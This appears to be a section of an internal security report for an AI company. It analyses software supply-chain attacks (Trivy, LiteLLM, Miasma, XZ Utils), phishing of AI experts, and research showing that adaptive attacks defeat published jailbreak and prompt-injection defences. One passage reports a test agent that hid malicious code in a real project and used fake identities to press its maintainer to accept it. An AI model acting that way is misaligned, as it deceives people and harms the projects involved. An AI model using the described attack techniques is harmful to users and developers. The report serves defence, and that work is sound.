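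For our company, confidential computing is most useful against a dishonest cloud administrator or another customer who has taken over the host. It would have done little against the vLLM flaw, which had to be fixed with an update, and it does not protect against an engineer who approves the wrong software.

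## A security scanner as the way into AI software

Build systems automatically download most of the software they use, so an engineer can let in malicious software without making any decision. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy, a program that thousands of software projects used to check for security flaws, and used it to steal passwords and keys from many of those projects. One of them was LiteLLM, the library mentioned in the first section that connects applications to AI models.

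### Packages, tokens and build systems

A package is a bundle of code, released in numbered versions, that anyone can install with one command from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The installer also fetches the package's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, and their dependencies in turn. A company can therefore end up running LiteLLM without choosing it, because its framework for building AI agents depends on it.

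Maintainers usually publish new versions with a publishing token, a long secret string that programs use as a password. Anyone who copies the token, or tricks a maintainer into handing it over, can publish under the project's name until someone revokes the token.

Most projects also use an automated build system. Whenever a programmer changes the code, the system starts a temporary machine that downloads the dependencies, runs tests and security scans, and sometimes publishes a release. That machine needs credentials, such as the publishing token and keys to cloud accounts, and often every program in the job can read them. Trend Micro points out that scanners are particularly dangerous when an attacker controls them, because they need broad access to whatever they scan.

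A project can specify which version of a tool it wants by commit hash or by tag. A commit hash is a fingerprint of one exact state of the code, so it always leads to the same code. A tag is a readable label, such as a version number, that points to a commit. The tool's owner can move a tag to different code, and so can anyone who has stolen the owner's credentials.

### How attackers altered Trivy

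In *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system and stole a privileged access token. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this theft to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw and the later stages to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

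On 1 March, Aqua disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the replacement took a few days and Aqua did not revoke all the old credentials at once, so an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to copy the new ones.

On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system, and all seven tags of a related component. The tags now pointed to a script that stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers also made Trivy's release system publish an infected version of the scanner.

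The attackers gave each false commit the author, date and message of the one it replaced. But the false commits lacked the GitHub cryptographic signatures that the originals had. Some were also dated 2021 although they built on code from March 2026. Anyone who looked closely could have noticed these signs, but few people inspect the history of a tag they have used for years.

Aqua Security contained the attack in about three hours. On 22 March the attackers published two more infected versions, this time as container images. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who requested the "latest" image could also have received malware.

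### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, name three weaknesses that let the attackers continue:

- The build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it accepted the infected one.
- Tests, scans and publishing all ran in a shared environment.
- The publishing credentials were permanent and sat in that environment, where the scanner could read them.

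On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM version 1.82.7 on PyPI, and soon afterwards version 1.82.8. Both contained code that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.8, this code ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

Published accounts differ on how the releases reached PyPI. According to The Hacker News, the security firm CloudSEK said the compromised build had published them, while LiteLLM found signs of a direct upload that bypassed its build system. CloudSEK later described these as different stages of one attack. That fits PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), in which the infected Trivy exposed a token that the attackers then used to publish the releases.

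The accounts also disagree about how long PyPI took to quarantine the releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time looks right, because LiteLLM's normal 15 to 20 million installs a week amount to at most about 80,000 in 40 minutes, even if every install fetched the newest version. PyPI calculates from the longer period that 40 to 50 per cent of installs accepted whatever version was newest.

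The attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer if their code had worked properly. SOCRadar says that a bug made the code start processes until machines ran out of memory, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how Callum McMahon of FutureSearch used the AI model Claude to help confirm the malware, then reported it to PyPI. Meanwhile, the attackers used a stolen GitHub account to close the public discussion of the problem, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam.

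### What Mercor confirmed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Record reported that Mercor confirmed a security incident about a week after the LiteLLM releases and described itself as "one of thousands" of companies affected. The company said it had contained the incident and hired outside investigators.

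Most of the other information comes from the attackers or unnamed sources. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The group released a sample that appeared to include internal messages, but SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained data from an attack attributed to TeamPCP. A genuine sample would show that the group had some of Mercor's data, but would not confirm the amount it claimed.

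Fortune (2026) mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed datasets belonging to Mercor's customers and details of their secret projects. An AI-generated summary from the OECD, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), says that Meta stopped working with Mercor as a result.

### How many organisations were exposed

In August, security firms published analyses of files that the attackers had apparently captured from build machines. SOCRadar examined 2,188 records, one for each organisation. The analysts had matched files to organisations using clues such as machine names and the email domains of programmers who had changed the code. SOCRadar rates 56 per cent of the matches as high confidence, 39 per cent as medium and 6 per cent as low.

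A match means that a file probably came from an organisation's systems, not that the file contained a stolen credential or that anyone used one. Volkswagen, for example, has 2,242 recorded build runs in the dataset but no exposed secrets. Another row lists 3,459 secrets from only six files, possibly because one machine printed out all its settings.

The matching can also name the wrong company. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a programmer whose email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, although the servers belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz. The analysis linked 118,829 of 433,909 files to 2,488 corporate domains, and many of the remaining files contained working secrets with no sign of their owner. The true number of exposed organisations could therefore be higher than any of these counts.

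In SOCRadar's records, 95 per cent of the organisations were already losing data before 24 March, so Trivy must have been the main source, although news reports usually describe all this as the LiteLLM breach. Only 103 organisations first appear on the day of the LiteLLM releases, which seems few for 119,000 downloads. Many of those downloads were probably automated repeats, or the dataset may contain little of what the LiteLLM malware collected.

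Far fewer victims have confirmed harm. The Hacker News lists Mercor and the security company Checkmarx, where attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to publish malicious software. The European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack had led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account.

In August, Australian police charged two men they allege belonged to TeamPCP, as Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports. The arrests did not cancel the stolen credentials, and TechRadar reports that some still worked nearly five months after the theft.

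### Pinned dependencies

Pinning a dependency means specifying exactly which version to install. Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image in March were safe because the image pinned its dependencies and did not install the infected packages from PyPI. Projects that had pinned Trivy's GitHub component to a clean commit hash were also safe from the moved tags. Projects that had named a version by its tag received the malware, although their developers might reasonably have thought they had pinned it.

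The 77th tag was also unaffected. Aqua gives two reasons in its advisory: a GitHub feature for making releases unchangeable protected the tag, and the tag already pointed to the code on which the attackers built their forgeries, so moving it risked drawing attention. Aqua warns against relying on the feature's "Immutable" badge, which GitHub also displayed beside the forged tags.

For packages from a registry, PyPI recommends a lock file that records each package's hash as well as its version number. The installer then rejects any file that has changed. The lock file has to include the dependencies of dependencies, because LiteLLM reached many machines as a dependency of other packages, without the owners asking for it.

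Pinning protects a company only until it updates. If an engineer had updated the lock file on the morning of 24 March, the file would have recorded the malware's hash, and every later install from it would have included the malware. PyPI therefore also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM releases. But it delays urgent repairs, such as the one for the vLLM flaw in the previous section, so a company needs a way to let those through. A cooldown also works only if somebody else finds the malware first, because if everyone had waited three days, the crashes that exposed the LiteLLM malware would have started three days later.

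### The Miasma worm

Miasma, a worm (a program that copies itself between victims) that spread in late May and June 2026, automated this kind of theft. It steals developers' credentials, then uses them to put malicious code into more packages and repositories, where it can infect other developers. It descends from Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that infected the AI company Mistral's Python library in May. Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026) treats Miasma's operators as separate from TeamPCP, so the Australian arrests probably did not stop them.

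Red Hat, a business software company, was an early victim. Its *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) says that malware in an extension for a popular code editor gave the attackers control of a GitHub account, which they used to infect 32 npm packages. Red Hat found that none of its products contained the infected versions.

On 5 June, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that the worm had compromised, including core parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* (2026), Paganini notes that this was Microsoft's second known breach in weeks involving the same family of malware, and asks whether the company had fully cleaned up the first. Microsoft notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded affected tools, according to ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant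 amid continued Miasma malware risks*.

Miasma also exploited AI coding tools. Researchers found that it hid code in projects and set it to run when a developer opened the project in an assistant such as Claude Code or Cursor. Downloading a project just to ask an assistant about it could therefore infect a developer's computer. ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* cautions that nobody had established whether the disabled Microsoft repositories contained this code.

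On 9 June, someone published what they claimed was the worm's complete source code, which makes it easier for other criminals to start their own versions. Dataminr (2026) says the code targets 15 AI coding agents. In another wave on 24 June, attackers used a maintainer's stolen account to infect more than 20 package versions in under three seconds (ThaiCERT, *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code*, 2026), too fast for any maintainer to intervene.

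### Malicious packages with valid provenance

The infected Red Hat packages came with valid provenance records. A provenance record is a digitally signed statement of how a build system made a package. It typically includes the package's hash, the source code's repository and commit, and the automated procedure that built the package.

Many projects now publish packages without a permanent token. Instead, the build system gives each job a short-lived identity token, which a thief can't use months later. The token identifies the job's repository and workflow, and the registry accepts the package if these match an entry on a list the maintainers have approved.

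The attackers took over an account that could change Red Hat's repositories, then added code and a small build procedure that requested a genuine identity token. GitHub issued the token, so they didn't need to steal one. npm accepted the packages, and the provenance records correctly described their origin. The company Cloudsmith, quoted by ITPro, found that ordinary registry scanners could not distinguish these packages from routine updates.

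A valid record is evidence that a particular build system made this exact file from the stated source. It doesn't show that the source was harmless, that anyone reviewed it, or that the person who started the build was the real owner of the account. A user can sometimes learn more by checking the commit the record names. Cloudsmith says the Red Hat commits were unreviewed and disconnected from the project's normal history, so a rule that accepted only reviewed commits from the main branch might have blocked them.

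Provenance would have been more useful against the March attack on LiteLLM. Those attackers apparently uploaded their files directly, so they could not have produced a genuine record from LiteLLM's build system. If users had expected one, its absence would have warned them. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted short-lived tokens, signed its container images and separated scanning from publishing.

#### The second attack on LiteLLM

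On 21 October, LiteLLM's official build system built, signed and published malware as version 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces this to a mistake in May, when somebody put an administrator's key in a public repository. Staff deleted the file after about three hours and noted that they had to revoke the key, but nobody did, and the key remained visible in the repository's history.

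In October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for AI coding agents, where they found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed permission only to propose changes to a few repositories, but this token granted all of the owner's permissions.

LiteLLM's release procedure built code only from the company's own repositories, so the attacker wrote a change that let it use a lookalike repository. GitHub rejected the change because nobody had approved it, so the attacker used the owner's power to override the rule. Publishing also required two people. The attacker had stolen tokens from two more engineers, and used one account to start the release and another to approve it.

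Until that week, approval had required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this to publish fixes faster. Wang points out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway, though this would have been easier to notice.

PyPI froze the release after less than two hours, so a cooldown would have worked again. The official container image had been safe in March, but Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that this time several of its tags, including "latest" and "main-stable", pointed to infected images. A customer who had pinned an older image by its hash would have avoided them. A customer who compared the release with the source code in LiteLLM's genuine repository would also have avoided them, but that takes more work than checking a signature.

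### What the stolen credentials could do to a model

The thieves mostly seem to have wanted credentials they could sell or use to reach more systems. According to Wang, in October they mainly wanted keys for using commercial AI models. But the machines that build AI software often hold other keys that would let an attacker change a model. The table lists some possibilities, which depend on what each credential permits.

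| Stolen credential | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Key to cloud storage | Copy or replace checkpoints and training data |
| Access to source code | Alter the code that trains or serves the model |
| Publishing token | Send malicious software to other AI developers |
| Control of a group of servers | Change the weights in memory, or the serving program |
| Key for a commercial AI service | Use the model at the victim's expense, but not change its weights |

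A stolen storage key could be enough to carry out Microsoft's attack on dormant neurons, described earlier. Someone who had taken over a LiteLLM gateway could also change a model's answers before they reached the user, without touching the weights.

A supplier such as Mercor is a less direct route. An attacker with write access to its datasets could add the few poisoned examples that a fine-tuning attack needs. However, Lapsus$ claimed only to have copied Mercor's data, which would be a serious loss of secrets but would not affect any model trained on the originals.

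None of the companies and investigators mentioned in this section has reported an altered model or poisoned training data. Most of their investigations looked for stolen credentials and malicious packages, so the lack of such reports is only limited reassurance. If our company had run the infected Trivy, it should have replaced every credential the scanner could reach and made sure the old ones no longer worked. It should then have compared its checkpoints and datasets with copies that those credentials could not have changed.

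## Deceiving the people who build and maintain AI systems

The attackers who altered Trivy stole credentials from machines. An attacker can instead persuade a person to grant access, and then there may be no stolen password to replace. Between 2021 and 2024, somebody using a false name gained access to XZ Utils, a widely used compression library for Linux, this way. They earned the right to publish new versions in less than a year and a half, and about a year later published one with a backdoor.

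XZ Utils is a general-purpose compression tool used on Linux servers, which run most AI services. The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands as root on affected servers, which is enough to copy a model or change its weights in memory.

### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages used it in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular distributions (packaged versions) of Linux. Yet it was a quiet project, with a single developer and about ten active people in its chat channel. In *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), Przymus and Durieux think this helped make it an attractive target.

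On 29 October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the xz project a small, harmless change. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes what followed. In April 2022, an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Tan's changes were taking too long, although xz's maintainer, Lasse Collin, had already accepted four of them. An account named Dennis Ens joined in, and both pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the work was unpaid. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he give up part of it. By the end of June, Collin was describing Tan as practically a co-maintainer.

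Many of the email addresses in this campaign had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the complainers were probably invented. But Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

Meanwhile, Tan did useful work, mostly documentation and translation, but also reviewed other people's code competently and answered users' questions. In December 2022 Tan created the project's new home on GitHub, which gave Tan ownership of it, and began adding code without going through Collin. By March 2023 Tan was publishing releases.

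### What the backdoor did

The target was OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use XZ Utils itself, but several distributions modify it to work with systemd, the program that starts other services. Systemd's library loaded the XZ Utils library, so code in XZ Utils could run inside OpenSSH.

In June 2023 a contributor named Hans Jansen supplied a change, supposedly for speed, that let the library choose between versions of a function when it started. The backdoor later used this feature to replace the function that checks a user's cryptographic key. The replacement ran any command sent by someone who held the attacker's secret key, without completing the login, and checked everyone else's key normally. As with the signature backdoors described earlier, a tester without the secret key could not have triggered it.

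Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024 and released it in version 5.6.0 the next day.

### Why code review missed it

By then Tan could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported. But even a careful outsider reading the project's code would probably have missed the backdoor, because Tan had hidden it in two test files. A compression library needs damaged files to test whether it handles them safely, and such files have no readable source code. The one clue was that none of the tests in version 5.6.0 used the new files, a fact Freund (2024) pointed out in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

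Tan put the script that extracted the backdoor in the release archive, which distributions download to build the package, but not in the public code. Release archives often contain extra files that the maintainer's tools generate, so a difference between the archive and the public code was not suspicious in itself.

Tan had also weakened the automated checks. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service looks for bugs in open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs. In July 2023 Tan asked it to stop testing the start-up feature that the backdoor would use, saying that the feature and the service were incompatible. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that a program labelled the request ready to accept because it came from a listed maintainer of XZ Utils, and the service's staff soon approved it.

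Przymus and Durieux studied 1,020 changes to the project, and a later review confirmed only eight of them as malicious. In hindsight, some of Tan's behaviour seems odd, such as how much time they spent on a minor project. But enthusiastic volunteers do the same, and a maintainer who treated them all as suspects would soon drive them away.

### Half a second

The backdoor had faults, and Tan had to hurry to fix them. In early March a memory-checking tool began reporting errors in the library. At about the same time, systemd's developers accepted a change that would have stopped their library from loading XZ Utils and so defeated the attack in future versions. On 9 March Tan released version 5.6.1 with a corrected backdoor and a false explanation for the errors. Jansen then reappeared and asked Debian to adopt the new version, and other unknown accounts supported the request.

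Andres Freund, who develops the database PostgreSQL at Microsoft, had noticed that logins on a test system were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, traced the delay to XZ Utils. The backdoor there caused it by slowly searching the login program's memory for the functions it needed. He warned Debian and other distributions on 28 March and the public a day later.

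The infected versions had mostly reached only pre-release distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. Red Hat's next business release was a month away. The backdoor might well have reached that release if its search had been faster.

A three-day cooldown would not have helped, because 33 days passed between the first infected release and Freund's discovery. The distributions' slow release schedules gave much better protection, and Tan and Jansen were trying to get around them.

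### An AI agent with invented supporters

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a similar attempt by an AI agent. *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In the most serious run, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

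Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* adds details from the institute's technical report. The agent hid the malicious code behind a genuine bug fix and used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the change and found it safe. A member of the public became suspicious, tested the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer, who rejected it. The institute has found no real-world harm from the incident. It could not establish how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it warns against drawing general conclusions from a few events under unusual test conditions.

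Like whoever was behind Jia Tan, the agent used invented people to make its proposal look popular. But Tan had done years of good work and eventually needed nobody's consent. The agent's whole run lasted 34.5 hours, and it had to convince a maintainer who had no reason to trust it.

A more patient agent could build a record of contributions first. Tan's most common contributions, documentation and translations, are easy to automate. Przymus and Durieux warned in 2025 that language models would make this kind of attack cheaper. Agents could also build trust in hundreds of projects at a time, rather than the few that the person behind Tan could manage.

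### The Axios maintainer

Attackers compromised Axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests, by deceiving one of its maintainers for two weeks. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack*. The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, has confirmed that the compromise began with deception. The Hacker News attributes the compromise to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

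Solar Designer (2026) copied Saayman's description of the attack to a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited Saayman to a convincing workspace on the messaging service Slack, with profiles of supposed colleagues. They then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was an update, and it gave the attackers control of the computer. On 31 March 2026 they used his account to publish two malicious versions of Axios, which stayed available for just under three hours. When users reported the problem, the attackers used the same account to delete the reports, but another member of the project alerted the registry.

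The attack reached at least one AI lab. In *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), OpenAI says that an automated job downloaded and ran one of the malicious versions. The job had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. An attacker who stole it could have made malware look like genuine OpenAI software. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran, but replaced it anyway. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

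OpenAI blamed its own settings, which identified a component by a movable tag and set no minimum age for new packages. It says in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it sped up the rollout of minimum package ages and better credential protection. But by June it was replacing signing certificates again.

### Impersonating AI experts

Other attackers want a person's login rather than their software. In October 2026 the security company Proofpoint published *Hallucinating Credibility*, a report on a group it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In February the group had posed as a senior Anthropic employee in an email to an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former deputy head of the White House's science and technology office, and then the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker.

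*Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (Markovic, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that began with emails containing no malicious links. The emails only invited experts to join a committee or contribute to a report. Anyone who replied received a link to what looked like shared documents, with a fake Microsoft login window. The page passed everything the victim typed to Microsoft's real login service, including the password and the one-time code that many companies also require. When Microsoft accepted the login, the attackers could capture the session cookie, a small file that keeps a user logged in, and use it to access the account.

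Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people, who worked on AI policy at places such as think tanks and universities rather than at AI labs. Proofpoint inferred that the group wanted to learn how the US makes policy, not to steal technology. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking.

Attackers have also targeted AI companies' staff. In May 2024 the news site Axios (unrelated to the package) described an attack on fewer than ten people linked to one leading US AI organisation. *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) says the emails were meant to install malware. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a much larger campaign, which used Anthropic's name and reached more than 2,000 organisations in three days. An email filter is more likely to recognise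 thousands of similar messages than a single polite invitation with no link, sent to one expert.

### Insiders

An insider already has legitimate access and may not need to deceive anyone about who they are. For example, an engineer who edits the training data as part of their job could poison it without stealing a password, and an administrator with access to the weights could copy them.

Lins and colleagues point out that bribing an honest maintainer may be cheaper than spending years establishing a fake one. Employment contracts deter insiders to some extent, but a careful insider will make any sabotage look like a mistake.

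### Training and login security

Staff training depends on people noticing the deception. Staff are often taught to distrust unexpected links, but TA419 sent a link only after the expert had replied, when it was no longer unexpected. Saayman, an experienced developer, said that everything about the fake company looked professional. These cases don't show how often training works, because an email that a trained employee ignores rarely makes the news.

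Fixed procedures are less demanding. If our company's staff always confirm unusual requests through a phone number or address they found themselves, they don't have to judge whether the email looks genuine. A rule against installing anything when prompted to in a meeting would have protected Saayman, provided he followed it when he was in a hurry and other people were waiting.

Phishing-resistant login works even if the user doesn't notice that a page is fake. A hardware security key or passkey stores a separate secret for each website. When the user logs in, the device signs a random number from the site, along with the address the browser is showing. A fake page has a different address, so its operator can't use the signature on the real site. This should defeat the relay that TA419 used. The company also has to switch off weaker login methods, or an attacker can use the fake page to request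 a one-time code instead.

Two-factor login would not have protected Axios because, according to a summary on daily.dev, the attackers took over Saayman's logged-in browser sessions. It also would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was using their own account. Lins and colleagues add that a well-funded attacker could give developers forged security keys whose secrets the attacker can calculate, though they cite no case of this.

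### Two-person approval

Under two-person approval, nobody can make an important change alone. Code-hosting services can enforce this by blocking any change until a set number of other people have approved it. XZ Utils had no such rule when Tan added the backdoor. A project with one exhausted volunteer can't easily adopt the rule, so Lins and colleagues also recommend that companies pay to maintain the software they rely on.

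The rule does not require the reviewer to doubt the author, but it does require them to notice something wrong with the change. The record from XZ Utils is discouraging here, because other people did approve several of the changes that helped Tan or looked suspicious later:

- Collin accepted Jansen's start-up feature, which looked like an ordinary improvement in speed.
- Collin also seems to have accepted a change in which a small typing error disabled a security feature.
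- The maintainers of another project, libarchive, accepted a change from Tan in 2021 that replaced a function with a less safe one. Nobody has established whether this was part of the attack.

Still, an attacker who needs several malicious changes has to get all of them past the reviewer. If a reviewer had a one in ten chance of spotting each of the eight malicious changes to XZ Utils, the chance of spotting at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. This assumes that the chances are independent, but a reviewer who trusts the author is likely to read all eight less carefully.

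The approvals also have to come from different people, but a computer can only count accounts. The AI agent under test used a second account to vouch for its own code, and the attacker in October's LiteLLM case satisfied a two-person rule with two stolen accounts. Checking identities would make false reviewers harder to create. Debian's maintainers, for example, meet in person and inspect each other's documents before they trust a new member's signing key. But people can lend or sell a real identity, and publishing the names of developers who work on privacy tools could put them in danger. Our company has an easier task because it knows its employees and can require both approvers to be employees.

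Finally, the second person has to approve what users will install. Reviewing the public code of XZ Utils would not have revealed a script that was only in the release archive. Automatically comparing the two would have flagged the script, but also harmless generated files. After the attack, Arch Linux began building version 5.6.1 directly from the public code, which left the script out without anyone having to recognise it. For a model, the equivalent is to approve the exact checkpoint and serving program that will be deployed, identified by their hashes.

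### Limiting what one person can reach

Limited access means giving each person only the permissions their work requires. It restricts the damage from an unnoticed deception, whether an employee is dishonest or has been deceived. Tan gradually gained control of the project's code, releases and website, and became a contact for its bug reports. If someone else had built the releases from the public code, Tan would have had to put the extraction script in that code, where others could read it.

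At an AI company, the engineer who reviews training data does not normally need permission to replace the finished weights, and the job that downloads packages does not need the signing certificate. Separating the company's internal networks similarly limits what each machine can reach. Some people, such as the administrators who repair the system when it fails, will still need broad access. The company should require security keys and a second person's approval for their accounts, even though both slow down urgent repairs.

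## Why published defences fail against attackers who study them

Researchers usually test a new defence against published attacks. Several defences described earlier passed such tests but failed once somebody designed an attack to get around them. Error-correcting memory stopped GPUHammer but not GPUThor, and Costales and colleagues trained a backdoor to keep STRIP's warning sign at its normal level. The broadest evidence of this pattern comes from defences for language models.

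### Twelve defences retested

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. In a prompt injection, somebody else attacks the user by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If our company's support assistant can send email, a message from one customer could tell it to forward another customer's records.

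The defences work in four ways:

- **Prompting.** The developer adds protective text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that a computer search has found to block known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
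- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that check text for signs of an attack.
- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs an agent twice, the second time with only a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data and not from the user.

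All the attacks repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues proposed new texts in four ways:

- **Gradient methods** calculate which changes to the text would make the wanted output more likely. They need white-box access and are unreliable for text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount.
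- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write better attacks. It had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each target.
- **Search** uses one language model to rewrite the most promising attacks so far and another to score the results from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 queries for each target.
- **Human attackers** took part in a competition with more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes.

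These methods already existed. Nasr and colleagues adapted them to each defence and ran them with more computing power than most earlier tests had used.

The table gives results for an agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to do simulated office tasks. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of its normal tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Tasks completed |
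|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard seemed perfect against the fixed attack, so that test was most misleading for them. PIGuard resisted the search best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many tasks as it did without a defence.

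The other defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent, but the search attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time and made the model do the attacker's task about as accurately as an undefended model would.

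Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. When MELON protected Meta's Llama 3.3 model, a search with no information about the defence succeeded 76 per cent of the time. After Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model MELON's design, it began writing instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising. The summarising run then looked harmless, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

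The attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, than against the other models. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a defence and 47 per cent with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a longer search would also reach a high success rate, but they did not run one.

For each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, at least one person in the competition succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69 per cent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29, of whom the best succeeded on 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search. Still, the organisers had not told the entrants which defences they faced, or whether there were any.

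Other studies have found the same. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. Using a small model, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of seven defences with the most successful adaptive one. It concluded that tests with fixed attacks make defences look more robust than they are.

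### The order of play

These results follow from who moves first. The defender chooses a defence D and puts it into use. The attacker can then study D and pick whatever works best against it. If s(a, D) is the success rate of attack a against D, the defender should plan for

R(D) = max s(a, D), over every attack a that the threat model allows.

A test with published attacks measures

R₀(D) = max s(a, D), over the attacks that people knew before D existed.

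The known attacks are only some of the possible ones, so R₀ can never be larger than R, and the test is either right or too optimistic. It is usually too optimistic, because the designer can adjust D until the known attacks fail.

Suppose our company is choosing between two filters, with these invented success rates:

| Attack | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Published attack 1 | 2% | 15% |
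| Published attack 2 | 5% | 20% |
| Attack designed against A | 90% | 10% |
| Attack designed against B | 3% | 35% |

Using the published attacks, the company would measure a worst-case attack success rate of 5 per cent for filter A and 20 per cent for filter B, so it would buy A. An attacker who studied A would then succeed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent if the company had bought B.

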